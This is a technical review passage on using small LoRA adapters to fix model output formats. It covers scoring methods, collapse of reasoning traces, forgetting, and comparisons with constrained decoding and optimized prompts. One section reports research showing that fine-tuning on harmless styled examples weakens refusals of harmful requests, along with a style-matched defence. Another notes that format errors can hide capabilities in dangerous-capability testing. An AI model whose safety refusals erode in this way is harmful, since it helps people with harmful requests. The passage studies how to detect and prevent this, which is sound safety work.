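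The team scored the outputs under two rules, because a stronger formatting feature doesn't show how much of an accuracy gain it caused. The strict rule counts an answer only if it is in the trained format, and the lenient rule also accepts other forms. Strict accuracy rose far more than lenient accuracy. Lyu makes the same comparison, with the strict score as $h$ and the lenient score as $f$.

A developer can check whether an adapter improved the answers or only their form by running a strict and a relaxed parser on outputs from before and after training. If the strict score rises by 20 points and the relaxed score by 2, the format gain is 18 points. The relaxed parser must still require a clearly stated final answer. If it accepts the last letter or number in the text, it will sometimes pick up an option that the reply had ruled out. The developer can find such mistakes by reading a sample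 of the replies on which the two parsers disagree.

### Evidence that the answers improve too

Liu, Nathani and colleagues (2026), in *WildSci*, made 56,000 multiple-choice questions from research papers and used them for reinforcement learning, apparently updating all the weights. Training raised the score of Qwen2.5 1.5B on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult questions in many subjects, from 31.5% to 42.5%. To check whether only the format had improved, the team tracked how often a program could extract a final answer. That rate reached 88.86% after five training steps and about 95% within 20, while accuracy kept rising afterward.

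Overall accuracy is the extraction rate multiplied by the accuracy of the extracted answers. If the accuracy of the extracted answers stays the same, raising the extraction rate from 88.86% to 95% would multiply overall accuracy by about 1.07, from 31.5% to 33.7%. Going from 95% to 100% would add less than two percentage points. Better extraction can therefore explain only a small part of a large gain after step 5, though extraction may have improved a lot before then.

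The results by subject are more convincing. Accuracy kept rising in chemistry, physics and engineering, which had many training questions, but rose more slowly and less steadily in law, history and philosophy, which had few. All of these subjects use the same answer format, so a gain from format alone should have appeared in all of them.

Learning a multiple-choice format involves more than producing a readable letter. Liu and colleagues attribute a sharp rise in accuracy over the first 100 steps to the model adapting to the format, although extraction of the answer letter had leveled off long before step 100. On a validation set with ten options per question, a model scored 66.6% after training on an earlier version of the questions with only four options, and 80.5% after training on the final version. The final version also had new wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of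 the number of options. Still, the model may have been learning how to choose among many options in addition to learning the science.

In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used QLoRA, which trains adapters on a frozen model stored at 4 bits per weight. Three copies of a model answered each question, then answered again after being shown one another's replies. The team then used preference training to make replies that agreed with the majority more likely and dissenting replies less likely. Neither step required an answer key.

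On school arithmetic, the accuracy of single replies from Llama 8B rose from 57.9% to 77.4%. Supervised training on the majority replies didn't produce this improvement. The paper attributes most of its gains to better reasoning and only part to formatting.

Some of its results look like gains in format, or at least in finishing the reply. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, and many of the original models' replies contained no answer that the program could parse. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.5% before training. Guessing would give about 25% if the options were in the prompt, so most of its answers were probably missing or unreadable. Training on three sets of mathematics problems raised the score to 16.8%, still below guessing.

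In the debates on school arithmetic, unparseable responses from the same model fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. The accuracy of the majority answer rose by 9 to 13 points, depending on the kind of preference training. The drop in unparseable responses is large enough to account for a good part of this gain, even though not all of those responses contained a right answer.

The strongest evidence for better answers is that the share of competition mathematics problems the trained models solved at least once in 20 samples also rose, by up to 22.4 points. Random format failures have little effect on this measure, because even if each reply had an 80% chance of being unreadable, all 20 would be unreadable only about 1% of the time. Replies to long problems might hit the token limit on every attempt, but Samanta and colleagues report that their improvements persisted without the limit. Preference training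 with adapters can therefore probably improve answers as well as their form, although the largest gains in the paper may reflect improvements in both.

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve the instructions that models write for everyday tasks. A language model judged the instructions, so no answer had to be extracted. It looked for errors that would prevent someone from reaching the goal, such as leaving out a required 30-day waiting period before a sale. Scores rose by more than 10 points for three models, and the paper reports that format compliance did not explain the gains. This method assesses content more directly than checking for a boxed answer, but the same judge supplied the training reward and the test score, so some of the gain may come from learning what this judge accepts.

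### Format errors in capability tests

Format errors can make a model look less capable than it is. In an extreme case, the school arithmetic model described by Galeone and colleagues scored zero because of its code fences. Smaller errors are harder to recognize because the score looks plausible.

One way to find hidden ability is to train only the format and see whether the score rises. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model merely for producing a box, whether or not the answer was right. Lyu reports that this raised its score on a set of competition problems by 13.8 points, about half of what rewarding right answers achieved. The format reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve most of those additional problems. (The result with 13 trained parameters may have a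 similar explanation.)

This also affects comparisons between models. In *Test-Time RL Alignment Exposes Task Familiarity Artifacts in LLM Benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) adapted every model, including the base models, to each benchmark's format and style before comparing them. According to Lyu's summary, the gap between fine-tuned models and their base models then largely disappeared, because much of the apparent advantage had come from familiarity with the test.

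Testers should therefore remove format errors before interpreting a model's score. The easiest methods are a clearer prompt and a more lenient answer extractor. A small adapter is another option, but its training examples should come from an unrelated subject. An adapter trained on formatted chemistry answers may also learn some chemistry, and the tester could then not tell which abilities the model already had. These precautions matter most in tests for dangerous capabilities, where underestimating a model could lead a developer to release it without adequate safeguards.

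A low score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the training may have hidden it. In Lyu's trial with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions, accuracy measured with a fixed answer extractor fell by 19 points after reinforcement learning. But the trained model more often put its answers where the extractor didn't look, or gave none. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell from 90% to 68% on one benchmark and from 70% to 38% on the other. Among the readable answers, accuracy was 73.8% before training and 75.5% after. The questions with readable answers may have been easier, so the model may still have lost some ability, but the 19-point drop clearly isn't a measure of that loss.

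An older example is GPT-3.5's chess play, which people discussed on internet forums in 2023. The chat version often made illegal moves when users asked it to play in conversation. A related model that OpenAI had not tuned for chat played much better when it only had to continue what looked like a written game record. The two models had different training, so the comparison doesn't show exactly why the chat version failed. But it was a good reason not to conclude from the illegal moves that models of that generation couldn't play chess.

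## What else the training changes in the model

Examples chosen to teach a format also share a style, a typical length and certain omissions, and an adapter can learn all of these. In published experiments, adapted reasoning models stopped writing reasoning traces, and one wrote worked solutions where it should have written labels. Small adapters have preserved general ability better than full fine-tuning has, though not after long training. The effect on refusals is less certain, because the main experiment trained all the weights rather than an adapter.

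### Why narrow training has side effects

Suppose a developer trains a reasoning model on 500 replies that are each a bare JSON object. Every reply begins with a brace, where the model would normally write the tag that opens its reasoning trace. The loss therefore trains the model to omit the trace as well as to write JSON, though the developer may not have noticed that the traces were missing.

The loss also determines which habits come under the most pressure. If the example has token $y$ at some position, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score $z_i$ of token $i$ is

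$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y]$$

where $p_i$ is the token's current probability and the last term is 1 for the example's token and 0 for all others. Training therefore pushes down every other token's score in proportion to its probability. If the opening tag has a probability of 0.98, it receives nearly all of the downward push.

The adapter also affects prompts unlike the training examples. Whether attached or merged, it adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$ to a layer's output for every input $x$, and no term in the loss keeps this addition small on prompts outside the training set.

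### Reasoning models that stop writing traces

In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained rank-16 adapters for four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The 2,674 training examples were chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate reasoning trace. The training was meant to teach chemistry, but examples used to fix format failures often lack reasoning traces too.

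Three passes through the data took about 2,000 updates. The team tested each model on 256 questions from the chemistry set, 256 from the school arithmetic set GSM8K and 256 coding problems, and averaged the results over two seeds.

A trace is valid if it is complete, contains text and can be separated from the final answer. An invalid trace is empty, missing or truncated, which means that the model started it but never finished it properly. The study's two main measures are

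$$\text{valid reasoning rate} = \frac{\text{replies with a valid trace}}{\text{all replies}}$$

$$\text{accuracy given valid reasoning} = \frac{\text{correct replies with a valid trace}}{\text{replies with a valid trace}}$$

If the first measure falls and the second stays high, the model writes a trace less often but still answers well when it does. Neither measure shows whether the reasoning is sound or whether the answer depends on it.

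The team compared two ways of formatting examples that have no trace. One puts an empty reasoning block before the answer, and the other leaves the block out. The table gives the valid reasoning rate in percent:

| Model | Chemistry, before | Empty block | No block | GSM8K, before | Empty block | No block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 60 | 96 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 84 | 62 | 59 | 100 | 80 | 45 |
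| Llama-R1-8B | 57 | 71 | 0 | 94 | 100 | 59 |
| Nemotron-7B | 73 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Depending on this small formatting choice, either 0% or 71% of Llama-R1-8B's chemistry replies had a valid trace. On GSM8K, the empty block worked better for Llama and Olmo but worse for Qwen. In all three cases, the better choice differed from the default in the model's own chat template.

After training, Qwen3-8B no longer produced any valid traces on chemistry, yet its accuracy there rose from 29% to 54%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Before training, 27% of its chemistry traces were truncated and those replies scored zero, so some of the gain probably came from finishing the replies. The training answers included a visible explanation, so the model may also have moved some of its reasoning there.

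On GSM8K, the empty-block version of Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace 60% of the time and answered 80% of the questions correctly, down from 95% before training. When its trace was valid, it was right 98% of the time. This looks as if skipping the trace caused the errors, but the breakdown of the invalid traces suggests otherwise. About 22% of the replies had an empty trace and 18% a truncated one. Replies with valid traces account for 59.2 points of the accuracy score:

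$$0.602 \times 98.4 = 59.2$$

The other 20.3 points came from replies without a valid trace. If the truncated replies all scored zero, as Olmo's results imply they did, the replies with empty traces were right about 93% of the time. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from traces that the model started and didn't finish. (It may also have skipped the trace mainly on easier questions.)

A model can keep writing valid traces and still lose accuracy. With the empty block, Llama-R1-8B wrote a valid trace for every GSM8K question, but its accuracy fell from 86% to 70%. It also scored 70% without the block, when only 59% of its traces were valid.

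Qwen's valid reasoning rate on chemistry fell to about 10% after 400 updates of four examples each, and to zero by update 700 with both seeds. The learning rate was 0.00001, a tenth of what Hugging Face suggests for adapters, and higher rates made the collapse faster. An ordinary format fix could therefore cause the same damage, although the study didn't include one.

Single-seed runs gave similar results with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and with mathematics or code as the training subject. Scores often fell most in the subject the model was trained on. For instance, the coding scores of the models trained on chemistry changed relatively little.

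### Leaving the empty block out of the loss

Twist and colleagues tested a remedy called loss masking, which gives each token a weight $m_t$ of 0 or 1:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The training examples contain an empty reasoning block before the answer. The block's tokens have weight 0, so they are part of the model's input, but the model isn't trained to produce them. A second version, called response-only, also gives the prompt tokens weight 0. For comparison, the team trained on reasoning written by GPT-5-mini, which produced usable traces for 90% of the examples.

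These are the valid reasoning rates after training, in percent:

| Model | Chemistry, masked block | Response-only | Teacher's traces | GSM8K, masked block | Response-only | Teacher's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81 | 83 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 62 | 71 | 24 | 69 | 53 | 22 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 62 | 54 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Nemotron-7B | 75 | 82 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

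Masking clearly worked for Qwen and Nemotron, which had lost all their chemistry traces without it. But Qwen's chemistry accuracy was lower with masking (43 to 45%) than without it (54%). Truncated traces explain this gap, because Qwen's accuracy was 53 to 54% when it finished the trace.

The benefit for the other two models is doubtful. With an unmasked empty block, Llama's rate was 71% on chemistry and Olmo's was 80% on GSM8K. Masking the block gave lower rates, 62% and 69%. A developer would have to try both versions on the model in question.

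Training on teacher-written traces gave the highest chemistry rates for three models but failed badly for Olmo. Most of Olmo's truncated replies ended before the model closed the trace, although it had plenty of room to continue. Twist and colleagues suggest that Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning may have interacted badly with the new training, but they didn't establish the cause.

Many training libraries can restrict the loss to the response, but this may not be enough to prevent collapse. If the library counts the empty block as part of the response, the block's tokens still contribute to the loss. The developer can check this by printing one processed example with each token's loss weight.

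### An adapter that failed in thinking mode

Training for one output format can cause format failures when the model runs in a different mode. In *GRADE*, Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-14B on about 2,000 examples to judge whether a tutor had identified a student's mistake. The model had to reply with one line containing "Yes", "No" or "To some extent".

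Qwen3-14B has an optional thinking mode, in which it writes a reasoning trace before its answer. The table shows macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three labels equal weight:

| Version | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Adapter | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Adapter trained with 1,000 more examples | 0.70 | 0.72 |

When the adapter was used in thinking mode, the trace was empty and the model wrote out a solution to the mathematics problem instead of a label. Each reply had 1,024 tokens for thinking, so the token limit wasn't the cause. Adapters for three related judgments, such as whether the tutor gave useful guidance, also scored much worse in thinking mode, between 0.24 and 0.29.

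Thinking mode alone didn't cause the collapse, since only about 1 to 2% of the outputs were unreadable without an adapter. The paper describes the effect of thinking on the untrained model as negligible, but the drop from 0.62 to 0.52 is statistically significant by the paper's own test.

The added examples made every output readable again. Qwen3-14B had generated them to balance the labels, inventing tutor replies that deserved a "No" or "To some extent". It isn't clear why this helped. The new examples apparently contained no reasoning traces either, and each score seems to come from a single training run, so the first run may have been unlucky. Without an explanation, a developer can't count on more data of the same kind to fix another adapter, so it is safer to test in every mode that users can switch on.

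### General ability after adapter training

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks that the new examples don't cover, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues, 2025) compared rank-4 adapters with full fine-tuning on Gemma 3 4B. The team trained the model to label each word's part of speech and tracked its accuracy on unrelated trivia questions.

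With 64 examples, full fine-tuning and the adapter both taught the model the task. Full fine-tuning also reduced trivia accuracy to zero, and the model began to label the words in other instructions instead of carrying them out. Trivia accuracy stayed stable with the adapter.

The adapter's advantage shrank as the training set grew. Trivia accuracy declined with 512 or more examples, and in the largest runs the decline began after about 400 updates. In another test, adding written instructions to the tagging prompts helped considerably when the adapter had been trained on only eight examples, but the model became worse at following the instructions as training approached 6,000 updates.

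These results probably overstate how much forgetting a normal format fix would cause. The adapter's learning rate was 0.005, which is 50 times what Hugging Face suggests. A fix with 1,000 examples takes around 190 updates. Full fine-tuning also used high learning rates, and at the lowest one it avoided severe forgetting but failed to learn the task. The experiment is better evidence that training an adapter can cause forgetting than of how much it usually causes.

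Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, found almost no forgetting in a much larger experiment. They trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen3-8B to sort 200,000 financial headlines into 35 classes, with only the class name as the reply. The range in the table covers the five best settings, each averaged over three seeds:

| Test | Before training | After training |
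|---|---|---|
| Headline classification | 77.3% | 80.0–80.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 62.2% | 62.5–62.8% |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 52.7% | 53.0–54.5% |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 84.3% | 84.3–84.8% |

The IFEval result is encouraging because it shows that a model can learn to write bare labels and still follow other format instructions. However, the team kept a setting only if it beat the original model on every test, so the table could not have shown a loss. Five settings passed, and the search took 432 training runs. The study shows that harmless settings exist, but a developer who trains once with default settings may not find one.

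Ashkboos and colleagues also switched thinking mode off in all their tests. They trained their adapters on replies without reasoning traces, as did Twist and colleagues, who used the same Qwen model. The model in the Ashkboos study could have stopped writing traces in thinking mode while keeping its general scores, and none of the study's tests would have detected this.

A further experiment added traces from a larger model to the training examples. To stop long traces from dominating the loss, it averaged the loss separately over the label and the trace and combined the two averages:

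$$L = \lambda \bar{L}_{\text{label}} + (1-\lambda)\bar{L}_{\text{trace}}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the model had the trace as context but was trained only on the label. Its classification accuracy without thinking was about 76%, slightly below the untrained model's, so labels learned after a trace apparently didn't carry over well to replies without one. In GRADE, labels learned without a trace didn't carry over to thinking mode. Both results suggest that training examples should match the mode in which the model will run.

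Lower values of $\lambda$ raised classification accuracy to as much as 82%, but the model's probabilities for the correct class were worse than after training on labels alone. General scores mostly stayed within normal variation. Adding traces therefore has a drawback, even when a larger model can supply them. It can also reduce accuracy, as it did when Kwon and colleagues taught GPT-OSS-20B to follow format instructions in its reasoning.

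### Refusals

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can refuse them less reliably after further training on harmless examples. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, tested whether the style of the examples affects this. They fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, using versions that asked for lists, poems, varied styles or no particular style. They measured how often the model complied with harmful requests in each style.

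Compliance with harmful requests rose after every kind of training, most sharply when the request had the same style as the training examples. List training caused the largest overall increase, including for requests in other styles, and varied training caused the smallest. Replacing some of the styled examples with plain ones reduced the increase.

According to Xiao and colleagues, this happens because the model learns to treat a style as a sign of harmlessness when every request in that style is harmless. This fits the results, although the experiment didn't examine how the model represents style internally. A format fix would create the same conditions if all its examples ask for JSON and none contains a refusal.

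Their defence, SafeStyle, adds 50 examples of refusals to about 10,000 training examples, with the harmful requests rewritten in the training style. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests in the trained style:

| Training style | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Style-matched safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
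| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Ordinary safety examples were enough for lists and code but not for poems and legal documents. Matched examples kept compliance at or below its original level in all four styles, and the styled replies lost little quality. The method also worked on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

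None of the styles was JSON. Applying the result to small adapters is a reasonable inference, because earlier studies found that instruction tuning with LoRA can also weaken refusals, but the size of the effect could be quite different. A developer can measure the effect by running a standard refusal test before and after training, once with ordinary prompts and once with prompts that request the trained format.

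### Low-rank training that preserved reasoning

There is also evidence that a very small adapter can change one behavior while leaving a complex ability nearly intact. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but reduced their scores in mathematics, science and coding. Rank-1 adapters on the MLP layers improved safety about as much and kept scores close to the original, with slight losses in some tests and gains in others.

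Higher ranks gave no better balance between safety and reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a mathematical explanation, using a simplified linear model that has mastered a base task and then learns a new one. Suppose the new task needs an update of rank $r_{\text{new}}$, but the adapter has a higher rank $r$. Under their assumptions, the loss on the base task is at most

$$C \cdot \frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{base}}}$$

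plus a negligible term. Here $C$ is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, and $d_{\text{base}}$ measures how many directions in the weights the base task depends on. If $M$ is the base task's weight matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$, then

$$d_{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}$$

If the new task needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 16, the bound is about 13% of $C$ when $d_{\text{base}}$ is 118.5 and about 97% when it is 15.5, so the spare rank can do much more damage to an ability that depends on few directions.

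The theory assumes that the two tasks use entirely separate input directions, which may not be true of real tasks in a language model. Its main prediction got some support from a test on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, in which the adapter no longer gave a good balance between safety and the ability to preserve, here instruction following. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that instruction following depends on fewer directions than reasoning. But this model was also much smaller than the others, so the test doesn't show which difference caused the result.

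Selecting a format may need only a low-rank change, which favors using a small adapter for format fixes. But the ability most at risk is following other instructions, and the method did poorly there.

The success with reasoning models is also consistent with the trace collapse. The refusal examples were unrelated to mathematics or coding, and Twist and colleagues found that models often kept the most traces on subjects outside the training data. Nemotron, for example, kept nearly all its traces on arithmetic but lost every one on chemistry.

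### Precautions that researchers have tested

Loss masking, a low learning rate and a low rank are the precautions with direct evidence from adapters. In Twist and colleagues' runs, lower learning rates generally delayed the loss of traces but also made the model learn chemistry more slowly. Four of the five settings that passed Ashkboos and colleagues' selection used a small scaling constant $\alpha$ and a learning rate of 0.00005, half the rate Hugging Face suggests. The evidence for rank 1 comes only from refusal training.

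Another precaution is to keep the examples close to the model's own style. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B on 80,000 coding prompts, apparently updating all the weights. They varied who wrote the replies, using the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two coding benchmarks:

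| Source of the training replies | LiveCodeBench-V5 | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.1 | 18.8 |
| Best of five replies by Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 18.3 |
| Reasoning by Qwen3-8B, final answer by the teacher | 35.3 | 14.0 |
| Teacher only | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| Both models, alternating within the reasoning | 62.9 | 25.4 |

In the last version, the teacher wrote the parts that solve the problem, and Qwen wrote the final answer and connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see". Only this version improved the model's scores on both benchmarks. Training on the teacher's replies alone made the model considerably worse, although the teacher was better at programming.

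Two other results matter more for format fixes. Training on replies selected from the model's own output did almost no harm, which supports making format examples by editing the model's own replies. Replacing only the final answers with the teacher's caused a large loss, so examples from a stronger model can be risky even if they leave the reasoning unchanged. The training ran much longer than a format fix needs, and an adapter might respond differently.

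Style-matched refusals have worked only with full fine-tuning so far, but adding 50 examples takes little effort, so they are worth including in the training set of any adapter whose users might send harmful requests.

An attached adapter that runs only on requests that need the format doesn't cause these side effects on other requests. When the adapter runs, the developer still has to check for missing traces, wrong answers and weakened refusals.

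## Whether prompts or constrained decoding do the job better

Better prompts and constrained decoding don't change the model's weights, so they avoid the side effects of training. For JSON and other formats that a grammar can describe, constrained decoding gives nearly complete compliance, and it works best when the prompt also states the format. Neither method gives the model an ability it lacks. Almost no studies have compared them with a small adapter on the same task, so we can only infer whether an adapter adds anything.

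### How constrained decoding works

Suppose a program needs the price on a receipt as a number, as in `{"price": 4.98}`. Small models sometimes write `"4.98"` or `"$4.98"` instead, which a parser reads as text. Constrained decoding prevents this in five steps:

1. Before generation, a decoding engine compiles the schema into a grammar or state machine that describes every valid output.
2. During generation, a parser tracks the current position in that structure, for instance "at the start of the price value".
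3. The engine works out which tokens could come next in some valid output and masks all others, which sets their probabilities to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token, updates the parser's position and goes back to step 3.

If $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ and $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, steps 3 and 4 give the new probability

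$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in A]}{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \sum_{v \in A} p(v)$$

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) defines the feasible mass, $\alpha$, as the total probability the model gives to tokens the format allows. Suppose the price must be a number, and after `{"price": ` the model gives a quotation mark a probability of 0.70, "4" 0.24, "5" 0.04 and a dollar sign 0.02. A JSON number can't start with a quotation mark or a dollar sign, so $\alpha$ is 0.28. Constrained decoding excludes those two tokens and rescales the rest, which raises the probability of "4" to 0.86. After "4", the model can write another digit, a decimal point or the closing brace, among other things. After "4.", it can only write a digit. Once the object is complete, it can only write the end-of-text marker, so it can't add a closing code fence.

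The mask doesn't make 4.98 any more likely relative to 5.98, since both are numbers.

### Gaps in the guarantee

A mask allows only tokens that can still lead to a valid output, but the model may hit its token limit before the output is complete. A JSON object cut off halfway doesn't parse. Reddy and colleagues found that only 90.8 to 98.0% of masked outputs from four models had the required structure. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports an average of 92.2% over four formats, up from 55.7% without a mask.

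Cut-off replies probably explain much of the shortfall. When Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, asked models to solve school arithmetic problems in JSON, the decoding mask left two models' parse rates at 98.6% and 98.2%. The mask should have prevented any syntax errors, so the remaining failures were probably replies that ran out of tokens.

The decoding engine can also fail to enforce parts of a format. JSON Schema has a large and growing set of features, and *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) compares how many of them different engines support. An engine that lacks a feature may reject the schema or leave that rule unenforced. Some engines also trade accuracy for speed. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks only the first two grammar symbols of each token, which lets some invalid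 tokens through.

Many requirements can't be expressed in any practical grammar. A schema can require a price, a currency and a list of items, but it can't ensure that the price matches the receipt or that the items add up to the total. In a small share of the failures that Galeone and colleagues examined, the output was a valid JSON object whose reasoning field contained the right answer, but whose answer field contained a different one.

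Grammars can describe formats other than JSON. A state machine can count to 42, so a mask could enforce the caption length that supervised adapter training mostly failed to teach, although it wouldn't place the line breaks naturally.

### What a mask fixed in small models

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt and calling functions. Each model did every task without a mask and with masks from two engines, Outlines and XGrammar. Both engines raised schema validity to 100% for every model. Content accuracy, which scores field values and function calls from 0 to 1, also rose for the four models that had format failures:

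| Model | Validity without mask | Content accuracy without mask | Content accuracy with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 92.9% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The experiment had 14 tasks, so 78.6% means three failures and 92.9% means one. It therefore provides better evidence that masks work on these schemas than it does about how often small models fail.

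The mask worked best on the receipt task. Two models wrote prices as text, and once the mask forced them to write numbers, the numbers were right. On another task, which required a web search and an email, Qwen3 0.6B called only the search function with or without a mask, because the search alone met the schema's requirement of at least one call.

A stricter schema could force a second call, but a developer often doesn't know in advance how many calls a request needs. Content that a model is forced to produce can also be useless. On the same task, the masked 1-billion-parameter Llama made both calls with every parameter present and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

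### An optimized prompt against a mask

Galeone and colleagues compared prompts with constrained decoding on school arithmetic problems. Without any format instructions, three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters solved 77 to 85% of the problems, but none of their replies was valid JSON, so output accuracy was zero. The team then tried a short handwritten prompt that asked for JSON, two versions of constrained decoding, and AloLab, a program that rewrites prompts automatically. The table gives output accuracy in percent:

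| Model | Handwritten JSON prompt | Mask alone | Mask and task prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 | 52.5 | 19.6 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 15.3 | 22.9 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3 | 32.8 | 46.9 | 85.8 |

All four authors work at Alomana, the company that developed AloLab. In each round, the target model answers sample problems and a program checks the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looks for patterns in the failures and rewrites the system prompt. After three rewrites, AloLab keeps the version that scores best on separate validation problems. Five such runs took 5,000 to 10,000 calls to the target model and 30 calls to Claude. The rewriting requires a capable model. With the weaker Claude 3 Haiku in that role, average output accuracy for Llama was only 61.0%.

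Some of the rewrites were simple. Gemma had scored zero because of the code fences mentioned in the first section, and the new prompt included an instruction not to write them. On competition mathematics, the handwritten prompt had suggested LaTeX, a typesetting notation whose backslashes often broke the JSON. The optimizer added an instruction to write "3/4" and "sqrt(5)" instead, which raised Llama's rate of valid JSON from 47.4% to 77.9% and its output accuracy from 8.5% to 39.0%. Evidently, switching to a format the model can produce more easily can work better than insisting on the original.

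The handwritten prompt was deliberately minimal, so it is a weak baseline. A developer who read a few of Gemma's replies would have noticed the fences and could have deleted them with a few lines of code. That might have worked as well as the optimized prompt, since 88.4% of the answers were already right and the optimized prompt reached 87.4%. For GPT-4o, which had the same problem, the figures were 95.7% and 95.2%. Code may be the safer fix, because some small models keep writing fences after the prompt forbids them.

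The comparison with constrained decoding is less fair because the prompt contained no format instructions in either masked version. The engine forced JSON from a model that would otherwise have written prose, and more than half of Gemma's outputs under the mask alone were exact duplicates. Lee and colleagues left this combination out of their own study because the output was incoherent.

### Whether the mask harms the answers

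For a fixed prompt, an exact mask can't lower output accuracy. Let $s$ be a complete output that is both right and in the required format. The mask never blocks any of its tokens, and at each step it divides the token's probability by a feasible mass $\alpha_t$ of at most 1:

$$q(s) = \frac{p(s)}{\prod_t \alpha_t} \ge p(s)$$

Nguyen and colleagues prove this for the answer that follows fixed reasoning, and the same argument applies to a whole output. Expected output accuracy is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that are both right and valid, so it cannot fall. The result also holds for programs that always take the most probable token, since a mask doesn't change that choice if the token is allowed.

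Constrained decoding protects an answer's format but not its accuracy. If a model would have solved a problem in prose, the token mask forces it to write something else, which may be wrong.

This helps explain the low scores in the table above. Qwen2.5's output accuracy fell from 74.3% with the handwritten JSON prompt to 46.9% with the mask and a prompt that lacked format instructions. If the engine and the scoring program accepted the same outputs, the missing instructions probably caused that drop, because the mask alone can't have.

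Nguyen and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 9B on school arithmetic but described the JSON format in the prompt. The model scored 0% without a mask, because almost nothing parsed, and 86.7% with one. That is close to the 87.4% from the optimized prompt and far above the 15.3% and 22.9% from masks without format instructions. The two experiments used different prompts and token limits, and Nguyen's mask also restricted the answer to a non-negative integer, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

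#### The cost of reasoning inside JSON

Asking for JSON can still lower task accuracy, even when the decoding mask isn't the cause. On a puzzle that requires the last letters of four names, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it had to reason inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned freely and then wrote a short JSON answer, with a mask in both cases. The gap was smaller for most other models, and Qwen3 8B scored slightly higher when it reasoned inside JSON.

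Lee and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the prompt and the mask. Across six open models, asking for a structured format lowered task accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Reddy and colleagues found the opposite pattern on competition mathematics, where mentioning the JSON schema lowered scores by at most 5.2 points and adding the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28.

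Scoring may account for part of this disagreement. Lee and colleagues found that their scoring program missed many correct answers in structured formats. When they used a language model to score the mathematics problems instead, the measured loss fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points. LaTeX inside JSON is especially error-prone. For example, a mask would let a model write `\frac` because `\f` is a valid JSON code for a page break, but the parser would then read it as a page break and corrupt the fraction. Neither study tested how often this happens.

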